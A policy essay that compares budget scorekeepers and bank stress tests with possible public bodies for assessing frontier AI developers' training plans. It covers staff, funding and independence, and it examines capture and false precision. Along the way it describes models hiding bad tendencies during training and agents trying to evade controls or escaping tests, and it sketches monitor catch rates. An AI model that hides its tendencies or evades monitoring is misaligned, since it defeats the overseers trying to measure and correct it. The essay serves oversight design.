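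Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) argues that outsiders should assess models during training, because a model might show a bad tendency midway through and hide it by the end, so that tests of the finished model would miss it. Evaluators could test the checkpoints saved along the way, inspect the training data, and review how the developer responded to warning signs. A developer that sees alarming reasoning may respond by training the model on examples of nicer reasoning. Doing this often enough may produce a model that looks better without being better.

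This work can be done during the training run, so it need not delay a release. An official would get evidence about a new model well before the developer's staff began to depend on it. However, Apollo admits that nobody has yet seen a scheming model outside experiments, so nobody knows how to test for one properly, even with perfect access. Evaluators can hardly develop a proven method without seeing training runs, but developers are reluctant to open their runs to evaluators who lack one. Apollo suggests beginning with old runs because their secrets are worth less to a rival.

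*In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026), an article from the think tank Brookings, discusses how to ensure that the access companies have promised produces useful results. The researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had more transcripts than they could read and still lacked some they needed. An evaluator who starts with a claim to test at least knows which records to ask for and what result would count against the company.

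*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) would make it easier to compare the strength of such checks. It defines an audit as one in which an outsider with deep access to non-public information rigorously verifies a developer's safety and security claims and evaluates its systems and practices against relevant standards. It proposes four levels of assurance, from an audit of a system over a limited time to continuous verification that should work even if someone is trying to deceive the auditor. The levels describe how far a reader can trust the check rather than how dangerous the model is, so an official could have thoroughly audited claims and still have no probability estimate for the risk.

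Unlike METR's conclusion, claims can be applied to a plan. There is no model to test before a run starts, but a public body could ask the developer to state what it must show before staff may use the model, and what finding would make it wait. An evaluator would check those statements once the model existed. Anthropic's 14-day wait before it uses a new model in research on future ones leaves time for a standard set of capability tests, but Apollo's examination of its four claims at OpenAI is due to take four months, so most of that work would have to happen while the model was still in training.

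## Staff, money and independence: AI oversight bodies beside budget scorekeepers

CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI models, has only 20 to 30 full-time employees, according to *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, a brief from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports President Trump's AI policy. If CAISI sent six people to one developer for four months, as Apollo has done at OpenAI, it would lose about a quarter of its staff for that time. CBO has about ten times as many employees, and its analysts don't have to negotiate for access to a draft bill.

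### Staff and budgets

CBO's budget for fiscal year 2026 is $74.8 million. In *Testimony on the Congressional Budget Office's Request for Appropriations*, Swagel asked Congress for $76.3 million for 2027, which would let the office grow from 274 staff in March 2026 to 285. In 2025 it had about 270 staff and $70 million, according to *Scoring the Score Keepers* (2026), a critical review by the campaign group Open the Books.

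The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) can operate with far fewer resources, partly because government departments write the first drafts of its costings. Its *Annual report and accounts 2025-26* (2026) lists 55 staff at the end of March 2026. The OBR spent £5.99 million that year out of a budget of £6.37 million, which the Treasury has fixed at the same level until 2027–28.

Sources disagree about CAISI's funding. The America First Policy Institute says the centre has no regular annual appropriation and has received $30 million in total since 2024. But IFP, a science and technology policy think tank, puts its 2026 funding at about $15 million, made up of an appropriation of up to $10 million and half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. The Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* also gives $10 million a year,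 so the claim of no appropriation is probably out of date. The centre recently became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but most proposals for its future still use the old name.

The Associated Press reports that CAISI's $10 million is about one-eighth of the UK AI Security Institute's yearly budget, which implies a UK budget of about $80 million a year. The America First Policy Institute puts the UK institute's total committed funding at over $330 million. The two figures are consistent if that commitment covers about four years.

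| Body | Staff | Yearly budget | Right to information | Power over private firms | Who can dismiss the head? | Published estimates | Published review of past errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBO | 274 | $74.8 million | Federal agencies' data | None | House or Senate, but not the President | Cost estimates and budget projections | Yes |
| OBR | 55 | £6.4 million | Government information | None | Chancellor, with the Treasury Committee's consent | Two forecasts a year, with costings | Yes, every year |
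| CAISI | 20–30 | $10 million, plus a loan | By agreement | None | The administration | Model tests, until it stopped publishing | No duty to publish one |
| UK AI Security Institute | Over 100 technical staff | About $80 million | By agreement | None | The government department it belongs to | Model tests and research | No duty to publish one |
| EU AI Office | Over 125 in 2025 | Part of the Commission's budget | Notifications, reports and compulsory requests | Evaluations, orders and fines, through the Commission | The Commission can move its officials | List of models with systemic risk | No duty to publish one |
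| California Office of Emergency Services | No AI team required by SB 53 | Part of the agency's budget | Incident reports and risk summaries | The Attorney General can seek penalties | The Governor | Yearly incident report from 2027 | No duty to publish one |
| New York financial services office | AI duties begin in January 2027 | Part of the department's budget | Registration, incident reports and risk summaries | The state can seek penalties | The Governor can dismiss the department's head | None of developers' plans | No duty to publish one |
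| METR (private) | Several dozen | Mostly donations | By agreement | None | Its own board | Time horizons and risk reports | Revises its measurements |

The UK AI Security Institute has slightly more money than CBO, so a small budget can't be the whole reason public bodies don't estimate developers' plans. The institute spends its money on testing models and safeguards because that is its job.

Pay affects who will take the work. The America First Policy Institute reports that the main federal pay scale stops at $195,200 and the scale for top officials at $250,600, while the median software engineer in the AI industry earns more than $500,000. Recruits from industry must also sell most of their shares in technology companies. Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap* reports that Britain has exempted its institute from the usual civil service pay limits. The OBR's non-executive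 members say the OBR also recruits from a small pool and can't match private salaries, but an economist who joins it probably gives up much less than an AI researcher who joins CAISI.

Protecting secrets also costs money. After the 2025 break-in, CBO expects to commit more than $7.1 million to cybersecurity in 2026, nearly a tenth of its budget, and it is cutting its staff to about 268 partly because of that expense. Frontier developers' plans would attract better-equipped thieves than most draft bills do. An AI estimator with CAISI's present budget could do little else if it spent $7.1 million on security.

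### Protection from the government of the day

A budget scorekeeper must be able to publish a figure that embarrasses the government. CBO's director serves a four-year term, and only the House or the Senate can end it early. In Britain the Chancellor appoints the three members of the Budget Responsibility Committee at the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), but the House of Commons Treasury Committee must agree to each appointment and any dismissal. According to the OBR's *Headline news*, the Treasury Committee recently confirmed Professor Haskel after satisfying itself of his competence and "personal independence". The OBR committee's members reported in June 2026 that no minister, adviser or official had pressed them to change their analysis that year.

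CAISI has no such protection. The Associated Press (AP) reports that its director lost the job within days of starting in April, and that the next one resigned after a few months. The head of its parent institute now runs the centre as acting director. The centre has stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Two former officials told the AP that the White House had recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to one of its offices. In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, citing The Information.

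Critics fear that the White House could soften or suppress findings that the industry dislikes. Others told the Associated Press that being closer to the President might bring the centre more attention and money, and a White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. These arguments for the move are reasonable for a team that advises the President on AI, but much weaker for an estimator whose figures Congress, the states and the public would also use. Those readers could not tell whether a figure was missing because it had been suppressed or because there was nothing to report.

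Even well-protected bodies depend on the government for practical support. The OBR used to publish on its own website partly to show its independence. After people accessed its November 2025 forecast before its release, it moved its market-sensitive publications to the government's website, and the Treasury released the next forecast on its behalf. The Treasury also provides the OBR's computer network. This dependence seems acceptable in return for better security, since the OBR's members still decide what the forecast contains.

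### What more money would leave unchanged

Budget scorekeepers study the governments that created them, so a legislature can change the law if an official withholds data, as Congress did for CBO in 2024. Scorekeepers still lose access to data sometimes. That summer, the Department of Education began getting some borrowers' incomes directly from the tax authority, which made the figures federal tax information. CBO has no legal right to that information for this purpose, so it lost an important input to its models of student loans and grants. It is still asking Congress to restore its access.

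An AI estimator would have to get its information from private companies that can sue, redact or delay. It would also need their information to check its estimates afterward. The Congressional Budget Office can compare its projection with the Treasury's record of what the government spent, but the only complete record of a training run's compute belongs to the developer. If a developer understated both the compute it planned to use and the compute it used, the estimate would appear accurate.

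Plans also change more easily than bills. CBO estimates a fixed text, and everyone can see the new version when a committee amends it. A developer can move chips from one training run to another in an afternoon without writing anything an outsider would recognise as an amendment. If five developers each had four plans and revised every one monthly, an estimator would have to produce 240 estimates a year. CBO's 274 staff publish about a thousand formal estimates a year, so at that ratio the work would take about 66 people. This is a rough guide, since CBO's staff also answer thousands of informal requests and write long reports. The estimator could reduce the load by ignoring small changes and setting a date each quarter after which it would not reopen a figure, as the OBR does before a Budget.

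Scorekeepers can also learn from new results every year. Open the Books, a critic of CBO, accepts that the office's routine forecasts have been generally reliable. It cites CBO's review of revenue projections from 1983 to 2024, in which the average error was 6 per cent. An analyst can see from those 42 years of results whether the office tends to guess high or low. If four companies each had a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe in a year, an AI estimator would expect to see one about every 25 years. The models would change too much in that time for the result to be much help in judging the estimator's current method.

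It could learn sooner from things that happen often, such as start dates, compute totals and minor incidents. OpenAI reported more than 80 losses of control to California, which would be enough to check a forecast of the number in the following year. But a good record of forecasting minor incidents would be weaker evidence about forecasts of catastrophes, which may have different causes.

Even a yearly review of errors takes judgement. The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR)'s *Forecast evaluation report* (2026) assessed a five-year forecast from 2020. It used a scenario from that July instead of the official March forecast, which was made before the scale of the pandemic was understood. The substitution was sensible, and the OBR explained it openly. An AI estimator would face the same choice every time a developer abandoned a plan, and could easily make its record look better by leaving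 out awkward cases.

### Bank supervisors and confidential plans

Bank supervision is a closer model for AI oversight than budget scoring in one respect, because bank supervisors work with private companies' secret plans. Since the 2008 financial crisis, US law has required the Federal Reserve to run stress tests, which estimate what would happen to the largest banks in a hypothetical severe recession.

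Each large bank sends the Federal Reserve detailed data on its loans and investments, and a capital plan that includes the dividends it intends to pay. Capital is shareholders' money, which absorbs losses before depositors or lenders do. The Federal Reserve writes one scenario for all the banks and runs its own models on their data. In 2025 the scenario had unemployment rising to 10 per cent and house prices falling by a third. The models projected that the 22 banks would lose about $550 billion in total and that every bank would keep more than the minimum capital.

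Under the rules in force since 2020, the result sets part of each bank's capital requirement:

buffer = capital ratio at the start − lowest ratio in the scenario + one year of planned dividends

Each item is a percentage of the bank's risk-weighted assets, and the buffer can't be less than 2.5 per cent. Suppose a bank's capital starts at 12 per cent and falls to 9.5 per cent in the scenario, and the bank plans dividends worth 0.6 per cent. Its buffer is the 2.5-point fall plus the dividends, or 3.1 per cent. If it plans to double the dividends, the buffer rises to 3.7 per cent. The official estimate therefore uses the bank's unpublished plan directly, and the bank learns how much extra capital the plan requires.

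An AI supervisor could use the same method without first estimating how likely a catastrophe is. It could ask every developer to assume, for example, that one in 100,000 tasks given to its agents leads to a serious attempt to evade controls. A company that runs 10 million tasks a month would have 100 attempts, and if its monitoring caught 95 per cent, it would miss five. Suppose the company plans to switch to a new model, triple the number of tasks and use monitoring that catches only 90 per cent of the new model's attempts. It would then miss 30 of 300 attempts, six times as many. The one-in-100,000 rate is invented, but the increase would be sixfold at any rate that applied to both models.

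The comparison is limited because the Federal Reserve can base its models on decades of loan losses, whereas an AI supervisor would know little about how often monitoring would fail on a model that doesn't exist yet. Banks also have capital, a single reserve that absorbs losses whatever their cause. AI developers have no equivalent. For example, strong protection against theft of a model's weights does not make up for poor monitoring of its agents.

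Stress tests can also miss the danger that later causes harm. Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 after rising interest rates cut the value of its bonds. The Federal Reserve's severe scenarios at the time assumed low or falling rates, and the bank was not yet due for its first test anyway. Similarly, a supervisor that tested AI developers only against theft by a foreign state would have learned little about the agents that escaped from OpenAI's tests.

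Supervisors have to decide how much of their testing methods to reveal. Banks sued the Federal Reserve in December 2024, arguing that it should let the public comment on its stress-test models and scenarios, and the Fed has since moved to publish more. Publishing the details lets outsiders find mistakes but also lets companies arrange their business to pass. The regulator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two American mortgage companies, published its stress test in detail and then left it largely unchanged as the mortgage market changed. Both companies were still passing in 2008, the year the government rescued them. An AI supervisor could publish its method and past scenarios while keeping the next scenario secret until developers had submitted their plans.

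### Proposals for more public capacity

The most ambitious American proposals would enlarge CAISI. The draft Great American AI Act would give it $100 million a year, according to the Cato Institute, which thinks this would leave a generous margin over the centre's expected costs. IFP estimates that CAISI needs $84 million a year to do everything the administration's AI Action Plan assigns it, or $26 million for a minimal version. The President's 2027 budget request of $27 million is close to the minimal version. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a House committee approved a separate bill in June that would write the centre into law.

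IFP's assumptions also imply a rough cost for an AI scorekeeper. IFP puts the full cost of one technical specialist at about $350,000 a year and adds 10 per cent for overheads. It then adds 10 per cent of that total for contracts and 8 per cent for compute. The 66 people estimated above would cost about $30 million a year, or 40 per cent of CBO's budget. Managers, support staff and strong security would add to that, but Congress could pay for the body from the proposed $100 million and still have most of the money left for testing models.

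None of these proposals for CAISI includes a duty to score developers' plans. The America First Policy Institute's proposal comes closest. It calls for a budget of $50 million to $100 million and a "frontier analysis unit" inside CAISI that would receive voluntary, confidential reports from American companies on the future of AI development. Every quarter, the unit would send senior officials and some congressional leaders a report with a classified annex. The reports could easily include planned training runs. But the unit would focus mainly on competition with China, and nobody would measure a company's plan against a baseline or publish a record of errors.

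Under the Great American AI Act draft, each large developer would choose its own licensed auditor, which the draft calls an independent verification organisation. Unless it engaged in wilful misconduct, the auditor would be immune from lawsuits over the developer's model. Cato worries that the companies being regulated could gain influence over the licensing system, but thinks private auditors would make it harder for a government to invent a safety problem to punish a company it disliked. Auditors would have a reason to go easy on the companies that choose them, as do evaluators who hope to be invited back. A public body could instead choose each developer's auditor and change it every few years, which would remove much of that incentive and keep the outside expertise.

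The draft's three-year limit would also apply to CAISI and the auditors, unless Congress renewed their provisions. The twice-yearly audits would start after the first year, leaving time for four or five rounds. An estimator that made one-year forecasts and had the same three-year limit would see at most two years of results, too few to show whether its method works.

Congress could instead improve its own technical advice. It had an Office of Technology Assessment from 1972 until the 1990s. Under a politically balanced board of legislators, the office wrote about 750 reports for congressional committees. It cost $22 million a year when it closed. Zach Graves of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, told Transformer that an equivalent would now cost closer to $100 million. Congress's audit office has expanded a science and technology team from 49 staff to over 100 to take on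 some of the same work. Such a team could help legislators ask better questions about an estimate, but it would have no more right to see a developer's plans than CBO has.

### Self-policing, capture and false precision

The Trump administration prefers to let the industry police itself, and there is a serious case for that. Developers know their models best and can change a safeguard within hours. Officials who act on thin evidence can also do real damage, which is in effect Anthropic's complaint about the order against Claude Fable 5. Cato describes that episode as an ad hoc evaluation rather than a regime with rules that companies could know in advance. Still, the administration is open to some public capacity. Its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told a House hearing in January that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources" (FedScoop, 2026).

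Self-policing works less well for plans than for products because outsiders have no released model to check a company's claims against. Each developer also knows only its own plans, so even an honest one could not warn the government that several very large training runs were about to coincide.

Any body that deals with so few companies risks capture, which means coming to serve the interests of the firms it oversees. This can happen without bribery or threats. The companies would supply an AI estimator's data, train many of its recruits and offer its staff their next jobs. Transformer reports that company briefings already fill much of the gap in Congress's knowledge, and that Meta alone spent $26 million on lobbying last year. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, notes that OpenAI's proposed federal framework would have CAISI develop its measurement methods with the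 companies it measures.

A staff shortage can help companies in the same way. OpenAI's framework would require CAISI to evaluate the most capable models before release, but CAISI could not block a release, and developers could release a model if CAISI missed a deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology concludes that the rule would bind developers only as far as CAISI had the capacity to carry out the evaluations. It also suggests that, because there are only about five frontier developers, a government-run assessment might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors.

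The America First Policy Institute's plan has a related weakness. It would make CAISI both a "front door" for companies that want government help and the office that assesses the industry's future. Staff who help a developer might find it awkward to publish an unwelcome estimate of its plans. In 1974 Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission largely because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power. An estimator should be separate from the office that helps companies, even if that costs more.

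An official number can also look more certain than it is. Suppose a law required extra safeguards for any plan with an estimated chance of catastrophe above 1 per cent. A developer whose plan scored 1.1 per cent, within a range of 0.2 to 3 per cent, could scale the plan back until the estimate fell to 0.9 per cent. If the range fell in proportion, it would still run from about 0.16 to 2.5 per cent. The plan would be only slightly safer, but it would no longer need the extra safeguards. The change in the estimate that exempted it would be far smaller than the uncertainty.

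Scorekeepers know this problem well. Open the Books complains that lawmakers went through several CBO scores of the Affordable Care Act, President Obama's health reform, until they got one they liked. Scores are partly meant to help lawmakers make a bill cheaper, and a developer that revised a plan to make it safer would also be doing something useful. The problem arises when people change only what the estimator measures.

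The same review shows how an official figure can mislead later readers. It presents the growth in the Act's estimated cost, from $788 billion to $1.76 trillion, as "a trillion-dollar miss". Much of the apparent error came from comparing different years. The first estimate covered 2010 to 2019, and the second covered 2012 to 2022. Because the main provisions did not start until 2014, the second period included three more years of the law in full operation, as the review acknowledges elsewhere.

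The OBR has responded to this kind of misreading by emphasizing the range of possible outcomes more. Its members say that a forecast is never just a single path. Journalists and ministers will probably keep quoting the central figure. An AI estimator has less reason to give them one, because its estimates don't have to fit into a budget. It could publish a range for the compute a planned training run would use. On risk, it could say only whether the plan adds to it and which missing facts would narrow the answer.
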